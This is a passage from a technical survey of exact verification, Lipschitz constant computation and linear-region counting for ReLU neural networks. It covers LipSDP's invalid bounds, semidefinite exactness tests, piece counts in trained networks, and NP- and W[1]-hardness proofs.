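| Wine quality: 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 1.74 | 37 s | 1.30 or 1.84 |
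| | MaxMin | 2.79 | 2.4 s | 2.87 |
| Wine quality: 11, 24, 24, 1 | ReLU | unknown | unfinished after 12 h | 1.19 |
| | MaxMin | 4.23 | 377 s | 4.70 |
| Bike sharing: 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 10,802 | 10.9 h | 5,895 |
| | MaxMin | unknown | unfinished after 24 h | 9,946 |

The ReLU run on the wine data did not finish, so the 2.62 the paper lists for it is not an exact constant. The paper gives this network the same layer product and initial bound as the smaller ReLU network, probably through copying errors.

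Running time depends on more than network size. The ReLU wine network took longer than the ReLU abalone network, although it has fewer neurons. Splittgerber suspects that the wine data leads to more pieces. MaxMin took much longer than ReLU on the abalone data but was far faster on the wine data.

Restricting the input region can save a lot of time. For the larger MaxMin wine network, the computation took 365 seconds when every input could vary between −1 and 1, 136 seconds for inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, and 5 seconds for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1.

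### How LipSDP works and where it failed

LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, which optimises a linear function over symmetric matrices whose quadratic forms are never negative. Solvers can handle these problems in polynomial time, but large ones still take a lot of computation.

For a network with one hidden layer, suppose we change the network's input by d. This changes the neurons' inputs by δ = W_1d and their outputs by η. The slope of a ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so every neuron satisfies η_i(δ_i − η_i) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which some non-negative multipliers λ_i satisfy

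L²‖d‖² − ‖W_2η‖² − 2·Σ λ_i·η_i(δ_i − η_i) ≥ 0 for all d and η.

For changes that occur in the network, the sum is non-negative, so ‖W_2η‖ ≤ L‖d‖ and L is a valid Lipschitz bound. The left side is a quadratic form in d and η, so the condition constrains a single symmetric matrix.

For the example network, setting all three multipliers to 4 proves the upper bound L = 2√2, which is smaller than the layer product of √18 but larger than the true constant of √5. No choice of multipliers gives a smaller bound, because the conditions let each neuron have any slope between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so they allow the slopes 0, 0 and 1 of the infeasible pattern 001.

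This version has one multiplier per neuron. Splittgerber used a more accurate "network" version for the ReLU networks where possible. The network version returned 1.30 for the smaller wine network, whose exact constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for the bike-sharing network, whose exact constant is 10,802. Neither value is a valid upper bound, so a robustness guarantee that relied on them could be false. The per-neuron version gave a valid bound of 1.84 for the smaller wine network but did not converge for the bike-sharing network.

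The exact constants show these errors conclusively, but a good lower bound can sometimes do the same with less computation. For the wine network, the steepest gradient found on the grid had a norm of 1.677, so the Lipschitz constant cannot be 1.30.

Splittgerber does not explain the errors. One possible cause is a condition on pairs of neurons that can make semidefinite bounds tighter. For any single network input, the difference between two neurons' ReLU outputs is between 0 and 1 times the difference between their pre-activations. This condition can fail when applied to the changes between two network inputs. If both pre-activations rise by 1 while one neuron stays active and the other stays inactive, the first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's does not change, although the condition would require equal changes. A Lipschitz bound that applied the condition to changes could therefore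 be too small.

If the network version has this flaw, its result of 11.22 for the ReLU abalone network, close to the exact 11.21, is weak evidence that it is accurate in general. The flaw would also matter for the earlier comparison with LipMIP, because Jordan and Dimakis used the same version and listed its results as guaranteed upper bounds.

### Semidefinite bounds that can prove themselves exact

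Some semidefinite programs can show that their own bound is exact, without a search through the pieces. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, developed such a test for networks with one hidden layer. What they call the local Lipschitz constant is not a slope. It is the largest change in the output within a Euclidean ball around a fixed input x0:

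max { ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖_2 : ‖x − x0‖_2 ≤ ε }.

This quantity can give better robustness guarantees than the steepest slope. The example network outputs 0 at x0 = (−0.2, −0.1), and its decision threshold is 1/2. Within a distance of 0.4, the steepest slope is √2, which only bounds the output by 0.57, too high to rule out a change of class. The largest actual change is 0.3, at (−0.2, 0.3), so the class stays the same throughout the ball.

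To compute the largest change, we can collect the number 1, the input x and the hidden outputs h in one vector v, and let H = vvᵀ be the matrix of all products of its entries. The squared output change and the limit on the distance are quadratic in v, so they are linear in H. The same is true of the ReLU conditions. For a neuron with input z and output h, these are

h ≥ 0, h − z ≥ 0, h(h − z) = 0.

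Products of the non-negative quantities must also be non-negative, which gives further linear conditions on H. The only difficult requirement is that H has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single vector with itself. The semidefinite program drops this requirement, so its optimum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

Ebihara and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if the optimal H has rank one. In that case, H contains an actual input and its hidden outputs, and the network attains the bound at that input. If H has a higher rank, the test is inconclusive and the bound is only known to be an upper bound. The proof relies on the conditions for products of non-negative quantities, and Ebihara and colleagues note that it does not work with the weaker conditions in earlier semidefinite methods.

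They first tested the method on a random network with three inputs and six hidden neurons. For ε = 0.1, the program took 0.05 seconds and returned a bound of 0.1088. The optimal H had rank one, and running the network on the input contained in H gave an output change equal to the bound.

They also applied it to a classifier for handwritten digits with 500 hidden neurons, which was too large to handle directly. Most neurons do not switch within a small ball of radius ε around x0, so a single affine function can replace them without changing any output in the ball. We can identify these neurons because the input of neuron i stays within ε·‖w_i‖_2 of its value at x0, where w_i is the neuron's row of weights. For one image of the digit 2 and ε = 0.1, only 26 neurons remained.

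The reduced program took 2,289 seconds and gave a bound of 0.1416. The optimal H again had rank one, and the original network attained 0.1416 at the resulting image. At x0, the score for the digit 2 was 0.2101 higher than the next highest score. This margin can shrink by at most √2 times the Euclidean norm of the output change, or about 0.2003, so no change of size 0.1 or less to the image can alter the classification.

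## How many pieces a network has

Exact methods are practical only when few enough pieces meet the input region. A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N conceivable activation patterns, but most of them usually match no input. The number of inputs and the widths of the layers also limit how many pieces the network can have, whatever its weights. The running time depends on how many pieces a particular network has in a particular region, and not directly on either of these upper bounds.

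These numbers can differ greatly. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons and therefore 2^300, or about 2×10^90, conceivable patterns, but Tran and colleagues needed only 421 stars in the run on network 2-8 described earlier.

The number also depends on whether we count maximal linear regions, pieces or activation patterns. Stargalla and colleagues prove that a network has at least as many pieces as maximal linear regions, and at least as many activation patterns as pieces. A lower bound on the number of maximal linear regions therefore also holds for pieces.

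### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, the borders of the neurons are hyperplanes. With m neurons and d inputs, they cut the input space into at most

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d)

pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m neurons. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this bound from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky. A layer reaches it exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position.

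We can prove the bound by adding one hyperplane at a time. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into parts, and each part splits one existing piece in two. In the plane, for example, two crossing lines make four pieces. A third line that crosses both at different points consists of three parts, so it adds three pieces, for a total of seven, as in the example network.

For 50 neurons and five inputs, the bound is 2,369,936, far below the 2^50 (about 10^15) conceivable patterns. With at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^m, so the bound excludes no patterns. For example, if a layer of 50 neurons receives all 784 pixels of a small image, all 2^50 patterns occur somewhere in the input space for almost every choice of weights.

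If the hyperplanes are not in general position, there are fewer pieces. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting the pieces exactly is a hard problem even for one layer.

### How depth multiplies pieces

The borders of a later layer are flat within each piece of the layers before it, so the one-layer bound applies again inside every piece. For six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, this gives at most 2,369,936^6 pieces, or about 1.8×10^38. The true maximum is probably lower, because all 50 borders of each layer would have to cross every existing piece in general position to reach this bound. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves tighter upper bounds.

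A network with a single input shows that exponential growth with depth is possible. The tent map

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. If we apply g twice, the inner tent passes through the whole interval once on the way up and once on the way down, so the outer tent appears twice. The result has four pieces with slopes 4, −4, 4 and −4. Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, use the general version, in which D copies give 2^D pieces with slopes ±2^D.

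Each copy of g needs one hidden layer with two neurons, so ten copies have 20 neurons and 1,024 pieces on [0, 1], while a single layer of 20 neurons has at most 21 pieces on a line. Thirty copies have 60 neurons and more than a billion pieces. Only one neuron per layer is undecided on [0, 1], because the other never receives a negative input. With D copies, all 2^D combinations of the undecided neurons' states occur, so having one input and few undecided neurons does not guarantee a short computation.

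Montúfar and colleagues extend this idea to several inputs. They divide each layer's neurons into one group per input, and each group folds its input back and forth over the same interval. With 50 neurons and five inputs, each input has ten neurons, enough to fold it into ten intervals. This divides a box into 10^5 smaller boxes, and the layer maps each of them onto the same cube. Any function the later layers compute on this cube is therefore repeated 10^5 times in the input space.

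For L hidden layers of n neurons, with n a multiple of the number of inputs d, the construction proves that the maximum number of linear regions is at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) · [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)].

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) had already shown that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons. In its bound, the exponent of n/d is L−1 instead of d(L−1).

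The next table applies these results to networks the size of those in ACAS Xu. The single-layer row shows that most of the possible pieces would come from depth.

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns of 300 neurons | 2×10^90 |
| Upper bound on pieces, six layers of 50 | 1.8×10^38 |
| Largest number known to be possible, from the folding construction | 2.4×10^31 |
| Maximum for a single layer of 300 | 2.0×10^10 |
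| Stars in the run on network 2-8 | 421 |

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* shows that a shallow network can have more regions than any deep one with the same number of neurons if there are more inputs than neurons. A single layer of N neurons can then reach all 2^N activation patterns, but a deeper network can't, because wherever its whole first layer is inactive, the later layers receive constant inputs and have only one pattern.

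### Why typical networks have far fewer pieces

Along a line through the input space, a new piece begins only where some neuron's input changes sign, so the number of pieces on a segment is at most one plus the total number of sign changes. In the repeated tent map, the undecided neuron in layer l changes sign 2^(l−1) times, so the bound for D layers is 1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(D−1)) = 2^D. To produce this many sign changes, each layer's output must cross the next layer's threshold repeatedly, which requires steep slopes or carefully chosen biases.

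Random weights rarely achieve this. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that the average number of linear regions on a segment in a randomly initialised network is proportional to the number of neurons times the segment's length, so depth adds no exponential factor. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a network that computes a sawtooth like the repeated tent map, most of the teeth disappeared.

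For example, if we halve the tent's height so that its maximum is 1/2, the next copy's second neuron never becomes active, and any number of copies together has only two pieces. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small enough changes to the weights never reduce the number of regions, since every region has positive volume. So a whole range of weights gives extreme counts, but that range can be tiny.

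For networks with d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick prove in their paper on activation patterns that the average number of pieces per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

(T·N)^d / d!

if N is at least d. The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' inputs are and how tightly the biases cluster. The authors also argue informally that the average total over the whole input space is about N^d/d!, which is roughly the number for a single layer of N neurons. The proof does not cover convolutional networks, whose weights repeat, and T could grow during training.

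### Counts before and after training

Hanin and Rolnick tested these predictions on fully connected networks with 784 inputs for classifying handwritten digits. They counted the pieces exactly, but only along lines and planes. Before training, the number of pieces on a line through the origin and a training image was close to the number of neurons. It fell slightly early in training and then rose, but stayed within a small factor of its starting value through 20 passes over the training data.

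On planes through the origin and two training images, the networks started with about N²/2 pieces, and this number also changed little during training. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, N²/2 is 1,800. In the earlier paper, Hanin and Rolnick reported roughly 40,000 pieces in part of a plane for three layers of 64 neurons. They compared this count with N² ≈ 37,000, but it is about twice N²/2, which is 18,432, so it supports the prediction only as an order of magnitude.

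Recognising digits might not require many pieces, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points, where extra pieces should help. These networks started with about 4,608 pieces, as N²/2 predicts. Training increased the number by only a small factor, though the increase was larger when there was more to memorise. On the hardest version of the task, training failed. Changing the learning rate or the initial size of the weights did not produce exponential growth either.

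More recent counts cover whole regions instead of slices. The next table compares six of the 2026 counts by Yarbrough and colleagues with the maximum number of pieces for a single layer with the same number of neurons. It leaves out their two Lyapunov networks, where many borders pass through the origin.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Single-layer maximum | Pieces counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
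| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 641 | 236 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 566,581 | 280,217 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 18,473 | 31,168 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 2.0×10^10 | 39,835 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 1.5×10^12 | 734 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 1.1×10^17 | 6,370,164 |

For networks with up to three inputs, the actual number of pieces is within a factor of three of the single-layer maximum. The Stanford Bunny network exceeds that maximum, which is possible only because it has more than one layer. For networks with five or eight inputs, the actual number is below the maximum by a factor of at least 500,000. The main reason is probably that the maximum applies to the whole input space, while the pieces were counted only within bounded parts of it.

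### How the input region changes the count

For a single layer in general position, the number of pieces in an open convex region is exactly one, plus the number of borders that meet the region, plus the number of pairs of borders that cross inside it, plus the number of triples that do, and so on up to groups of d. In the example network, all three borders meet the box [−1, 2]² and all three of their crossing points lie inside it, so the box has 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. Only the border x1 + x2 = 1 enters the open unit square, so the square has 1 + 1 = 2 pieces.

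The larger groups account for most of the pieces when there are several inputs. For 300 neurons and five inputs, 98% of the single-layer maximum comes from points where five borders meet. A small region contains few of these points. If the borders are spread evenly, halving every side of the region divides the expected number of such points inside it by 2^5 = 32. With two inputs, the factor is 2^2 = 4.

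Bak and colleagues call the number of patterns the most important factor in running time that they cannot control. In their ACAS Xu experiments, the search for property 7, which allows every input, went through hundreds of times as many patterns as the search for property 2 on network 4-2. The networks differ as well as the regions, so this is not a controlled comparison.

The size of a region matters only relative to the spacing of the borders between pieces. Multiplying all of a network's biases by 10 enlarges the arrangement of pieces tenfold around the origin. The total number of pieces stays the same, but a fixed box around the origin covers a smaller part of the arrangement and usually meets fewer pieces.

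In Hanin and Rolnick's digit networks, the average distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. This distance shrinks as networks grow, which helps explain why a single piece rarely determines the robustness radius of an ordinarily trained network.

### Undecided neurons and input dimension

The number of undecided neurons gives a quick estimate of how hard a region is. If u neurons are undecided and no borders coincide, the region contains at least u + 1 and at most 2^u pieces. Parallel borders give the minimum, and the repeated tent map reaches the maximum. Eight undecided neurons allow at most 256 patterns, so the ACAS Xu run, which produced 421 stars, had at least nine.

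If all undecided neurons are in one layer, we can replace 2^u with the single-layer bound for u neurons. With 20 undecided neurons, this gives at most 211 pieces for two inputs and 21,700 for five. For 20 or more inputs, the bound is 2^20, or about a million.

Image networks are difficult for exact methods even though they have few pieces along a line. A digit network with three layers of 32 neurons has about 96 pieces on a typical line. If its 32 first-layer borders are in general position, the first layer alone divides the full 784-dimensional input space into 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, pieces. Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of pieces does not help, because it allows 2^N pieces per unit of volume when the number of neurons, N, is smaller than the number of inputs.

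A small ball around one image can still contain few pieces if most neurons' pre-activations don't change sign within it. So the training penalty of Croce and colleagues can help without reducing the number of pieces in the whole input space.

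## Proven limits on exact computation

Every exact method described so far takes exponential time in the worst case. Under widely believed assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can quickly perform exact verification or compute exact Lipschitz constants for all ReLU networks, even if the networks are limited to one hidden layer.

### NP-hardness, W[1]-hardness and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

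An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of S, the number of bits needed to write the problem down. NP is the class of yes/no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a graph contains a clique of size k, meaning k vertices that are all joined to one another. A list of those vertices is a short proof.

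A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers assume none exists (P ≠ NP).

Parameterised complexity treats one quantity, such as the number of inputs d, separately from the total size S. This can help show which feature of a problem makes it hard, which NP-hardness alone does not. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in g(d)·poly(S) steps, where g can be any function but the power of S must not depend on d. For d = 10 and S = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^d·S² steps needs about a billion, while one that takes S^d steps needs 10^30.

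If a problem is W[1]-hard, a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding cliques of size k, with k as the parameter. Researchers believe no such algorithm exists.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. 3-SAT is the problem of making a logical formula true when each of its clauses has at most three terms. If the hypothesis holds, the time needed to find a clique of size k among v vertices has an exponent of v that must grow in proportion to k, so trying all groups of k vertices is close to the best possible method.

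Papers also count layers differently. An ℓ-layer network in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) has ℓ − 1 hidden layers. We count only hidden layers and write H for their number.

### Verification is hard with one hidden layer

Deciding whether some input in a region leads to an unsafe output is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because an activation pattern is a short proof that one linear program can check. Froese and colleagues credit the proofs that it is NP-hard to Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, and to Sälzer and Lange, who showed it for very simple networks.

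Froese and colleagues give a new proof that needs only one hidden layer and few inputs. They start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask whether it contains a clique with one vertex of each colour, which is also NP-hard and W[1]-hard. They then translate the graph into a network with one input per colour:

1. Give every vertex a different positive whole number, chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. The list 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 has this property.
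2. For every vertex, build a spike from three ReLUs. It equals 1 when the input for the vertex's colour matches the vertex's number, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8.
3. For every edge, build a spike in the sum of two inputs. It equals 1 when this sum matches the sum of the two vertices' numbers, and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.
4. Add up all the spikes to get the output.

Spikes for the same colour, or for the same pair of colours, never overlap, so each colour and each pair contributes at most 1 to the output. The output is therefore at most T = k + k(k − 1)/2. If there is a clique, the output reaches T when the inputs are the numbers assigned to the clique's vertices.

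Without a clique, the output never exceeds T − 1. Suppose every colour contributes a positive amount. Each input is then within 1/8 of some vertex's number, which selects one vertex per colour. The sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of the two selected vertices' numbers, so that pair of colours contributes only if an edge joins those vertices. Since the selected vertices do not form a clique, at least one pair contributes 0.

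For example, suppose the red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, the blue vertices have 4 and 8, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. Here T = 3. The network outputs 3 at (1, 8), but only 2 at (2, 4), because 2 + 4 = 6 does not match the edge's sum of 9. Without the edge, the network's highest output is 2.

A verifier that can decide whether the output stays at or below T − 1 can therefore detect cliques. For v vertices and e edges, the network has 3(v + e) hidden neurons, and the verifier only needs to check the box where every input runs from 0 to v³. The translation takes polynomial time, so verification is NP-hard. The number of inputs equals k, so verification is also W[1]-hard with the number of inputs as the parameter.

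Approximating the network's highest output is just as hard. If we subtract T − 1 from the output, the maximum is 1 with a clique and at most 0 without one. Any method that approximates the maximum within some factor, however large, would distinguish these cases.

Froese and colleagues also remove all the biases from this network at the cost of one extra input. Without biases, a network with one hidden layer has a positive output somewhere exactly when the zonotope generated by the neurons with positive output weights is not contained in the zonotope generated by those with negative output weights. For the example network without its bias, the first zonotope is the unit square and the second is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The segment does not contain the square, so the output is positive somewhere, such as at (1, −1). Deciding whether one zonotope contains another is therefore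 W[1]-hard in the dimension.

### How close enumeration is to the limit

Froese and colleagues also analyse the running time of the layer-by-layer enumeration described earlier. If each of the H hidden layers has at most n neurons and the number of inputs d is fixed, the bound from the previous section gives at most on the order of n^(Hd) pieces. Each piece needs only a few linear programs, so the total time is

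n^(Hd) · poly(S).

This covers verification with polyhedral input and output sets, the maximum output and the Lipschitz constant. The running time is polynomial if the input dimension d and the number of hidden layers H are both fixed, but the exponent can be very large. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers, Hd is 30.

The clique construction shows that this exponent has to grow with d. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then for any fixed number of hidden layers and any function g, no algorithm can verify every network in g(d)·S^(o(d)) steps. Froese and colleagues therefore call enumeration "essentially optimal", but the bound limits only how the exponent grows with d. An algorithm with exponent d/2 instead of Hd is still possible, and for six hidden layers its exponent would be 12 times smaller.

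More depth also makes verification hard for higher classes in the series W[1], W[2], W[3] and so on, where each class contains the one before it and is probably larger. Froese and colleagues prove that verification with H hidden layers is W[H]-hard in the number of inputs. For two or more hidden layers, the networks in their proof evaluate logical formulas. The inputs select which variables are true, the first layer decodes this selection, and each later layer handles one level of "and" or "or". For instance, if t is the sum of several values between 0 and 1, ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is positive exactly when at least one of them is positive, so it acts as an "or".

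### The Lipschitz constant and the largest cut of a graph

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the global Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. Their proof reduces a quadratic optimisation problem on a hypercube to this computation. A shorter proof uses the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's largest cut, which is a division of its vertices into two groups with the most edges between them.

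Give every edge of the graph a direction, and build a network with one input per edge and one hidden neuron per vertex. Each neuron adds the inputs of the edges that start at its vertex and subtracts those of the edges that end there. There are no biases, and the output is the sum of all the neurons:

f(x) = Σ_v ReLU(c_v·x),

where the vector c_v has the entry 1 for each edge that starts at vertex v, −1 for each edge that ends there, and 0 for all others.

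**The squared norm of the gradient is the size of a cut.** On any piece, the gradient is the sum of c_v over the active neurons. An edge's entry is 1 or −1 if exactly one of its ends is active. The entry is 0 if neither end is active, or if both are, because the 1 and −1 cancel. The squared Euclidean norm is therefore the number of edges between active and inactive vertices, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the largest cut. Li and colleagues use this identity between norm and cut size in their own hardness proof.

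**The network attains the largest cut.** The pattern for the largest cut might be infeasible, so the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant needs a separate argument. Let z be the sum of c_v over the vertices on one side of the largest cut. For these vertices ReLU(c_v·z) ≥ c_v·z, and for all others ReLU(c_v·z) ≥ 0. Adding them gives f(z) ≥ z·z = ‖z‖². Since f(0) = 0, the output changes by at least ‖z‖² over a distance of ‖z‖, so the Lipschitz constant is at least ‖z‖.

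The constant therefore equals the square root of the size of the largest cut, so an algorithm that computes the constant in polynomial time would also find that size. The second step works only because all the output weights are positive. In the example network from earlier sections, the third neuron has a negative output weight, and the infeasible pattern 001 gives a slope that the network never reaches.

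For a triangle with its edges directed in a circle, the network is

f(x1, x2, x3) = ReLU(x1 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x3 − x2).

The largest cut separates one vertex from the other two and has size 2, so the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is √2.

The Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even to approximate within any factor below √(17/16), or about 1.03, because the largest cut is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below 17/16. Li and colleagues prove this bound for a similar network with several outputs, which they use to study controllers that solve a quadratic program at every step.

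Froese and colleagues prove that having few inputs does not make the problem easier, which the cut networks could not show because they have as many inputs as the graph has edges. With one hidden layer, computing the constant is NP-hard and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs for every p-norm, including the sum norm and the maximum norm. The proof adds to the clique network an input that shifts all the other inputs together. If the graph has the required clique, all the spikes rise at once on some piece and the constant is at least 8T². Otherwise, the constant is at most 8T² − 8.

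### Two hidden layers rule out any approximation factor

The relative gap between 8T² and 8T² − 8 is small, so it only rules out exact or very accurate computation. A second hidden layer makes the ratio between the two cases infinite. Let g be the clique network with T − 1 subtracted from its output. The second layer applies a ReLU to g. Without a clique, g is never positive, so ReLU(g) is 0 everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. With a clique, ReLU(g) is positive somewhere, and so is its Lipschitz constant.

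Approximating a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant within any factor would show whether the constant is zero. Froese and colleagues conclude that this approximation is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs, for every p-norm.

This might seem to depend on networks that are constant, which nobody would want to analyse. But the argument still works if we add a slope and consider

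x1 + 1,000,000·ReLU(g(x)).

Without a clique, the constant is exactly 1. With a clique of at least two vertices, changing x2 by 1/8 from the clique's input reduces the spike for the second colour from 1 to 0, so ReLU(g) also falls from 1 to 0. The constant is therefore at least 8,000,000. We can replace the million with a much larger number without making the network much longer to write down.

Jordan and Dimakis had already proved that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the Lipschitz constant within a factor of about S^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. Their result covers the sum norm and the maximum norm. They related the problem to finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them.

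These results also limit the fast upper bounds discussed earlier, such as the layer product and LipSDP. If P ≠ NP, any upper bound computable in polynomial time overestimates the Lipschitz constant by arbitrarily large factors on some networks with two hidden layers. Such a bound may still be accurate on the networks people train.

Three simpler questions also become hard at the second hidden layer: whether a network computes zero everywhere, an affine function or a convex function. With one hidden layer, we can answer them in polynomial time by grouping the neurons that share a border and checking whether their changes in slope cancel or add up to a convex bend. In the earlier network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for example, the two bends cancel. With two hidden layers, the questions are hard because ReLU(g) is zero, affine or convex only if the graph has no clique.

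### Convex networks are easier in some norms

An input-convex network has non-negative weights in every layer after the first, which makes its output a convex function of its inputs. Finding its lowest output takes polynomial time. Whether its Lipschitz constant is also easy to compute depends on the norm:

| Norm of the inputs | General network, one hidden layer | Input-convex network, one hidden layer |
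|---|---|---|
| Sum norm | NP-hard and W[1]-hard | polynomial time |
| Euclidean norm | NP-hard and W[1]-hard | NP-hard and W[1]-hard |
| Maximum norm | NP-hard and W[1]-hard | NP-hard, but 2^d·poly(S) steps are enough |

We can see where the difference comes from by setting all the biases to zero. This does not change the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network, although it can change that of a general network. If f_0 is the network without biases, the constant equals

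max { f_0(x) : ‖x‖_p ≤ 1 }.

A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. In the sum norm, the unit ball has only 2d corners, where one input is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. In the maximum norm, the ball is a cube with 2^d corners. The Euclidean ball has no corners, so there is no finite list of points to check.

For the triangle network, f_0 is 1 at every corner of the sum-norm ball, so the constant is 1 in that norm. In the maximum norm, the highest value at a corner is 2, for example at (1, −1, 1), so the constant is 2. For an input-convex network with 20 inputs, the maximum norm requires evaluating about a million corners. Froese and colleagues prove that both methods work for any number of hidden layers, using one linear program per corner, though evaluating f_0 at each corner gives the same values.

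Two papers settle the Euclidean case. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with a single hidden layer, no biases and all output weights equal to 1. *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves W[1]-hardness for every fixed rational p greater than 1, which does not include the maximum norm. It also shows that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to d, as it does for general networks. Das and colleagues mention several independent proofs from around the same time, including one by an AI system.

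Approximation is more promising for these networks. Froese and colleagues cite a randomised method for networks with one hidden layer and d inputs that finds the Lipschitz constant to within a relative error of ε in about (1 + 2/ε)^d·poly(S) steps. With five inputs, the first factor is about 4 million for an error of 10% and 330 billion for an error of 1%. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable, no deterministic method can run in time g(d)·poly(S, 1/ε), so the power of 1/ε must depend on d.

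### One input is enough if the network is deep

Froese and colleagues prove that if the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input, whose linear pieces are just intervals.

The networks that evaluate logical formulas take k whole numbers from a limited range as inputs. The proof combines these into one input by storing them as the digits of a single number. For example, 385 stores 3, 8 and 5. The first hidden layer finds the hundreds digit by counting how many of the numbers 100, 200, …, 900 are at most 385. For each of these numbers, it uses a pair of ReLUs whose combined output rises from 0 to 1 just below that number. The network then subtracts 300 and finds the next digit in the same way. Once it has found all the digits, the remaining layers evaluate the formula.

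Non-integer inputs can produce non-integer digits. This causes no false positives, because if the formula has no solution, its network has no positive output on real inputs.

This result is consistent with the enumeration bound, which is n^H·poly(S) for d = 1. This bound is polynomial for a fixed number of layers but exponential if the number of layers grows, so having few inputs guarantees polynomial time only if the depth is also limited. We can also spread the k digits over d inputs and decode them in about k/d layers. The product of inputs and layers then stays roughly proportional to k, so the exponent of the enumeration bound essentially has to contain this product.

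Computing the Lipschitz constant is also hard for deep networks with one input. Li and colleagues prove that approximating it within a factor below 22/21 is NP-hard. They use repeated tent maps to create a separate interval for each true/false assignment to a formula's variables. Froese and colleagues extend the hardness result to any approximation factor.

We can easily check whether a network with one input can output every real number by setting its biases to zero and evaluating it at 1 and −1. The original network can output every real number if and only if one result is positive and the other is negative. With two inputs and unlimited depth, this question is NP-hard too.

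### Counting the pieces is hard too

If we could quickly count a network's linear pieces, we would know in advance how long it would take to enumerate them. But Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard with one hidden layer, for all six definitions of "linear region". #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, so a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the cliques of a given size in a graph.

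The proof constructs a network from a graph, with one input per vertex and one neuron per edge. The neuron for an edge between vertices i and j computes ReLU(x_i − x_j). Within a piece, the same end of each edge always has the larger input, so we can draw an arrow from that end to the other. These arrows cannot form a cycle, because the input values fall at every step. Conversely, every way of directing the edges without a cycle corresponds to one piece. Counting these ways is known to be #P-hard, so counting the pieces is too.

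The triangle network from the cut example also has this form. Its three edges can be directed in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so it has six pieces, one for each possible order of x1, x2 and x3.

Stargalla and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one maximal linear region. They also report that, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of regions within an exponential factor. Counting the regions does not need much memory, however, because a program can go through all the activation patterns one at a time, test each with linear programs, and store only the current total.

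### What hardness means for trained networks

These worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every network, but they don't determine how long the computation takes on any particular network. For example, several complete verifiers solve every instance in the ACAS Xu benchmark within minutes. Jordan and Dimakis note that mixed-integer solvers usually take far less time than the worst case.

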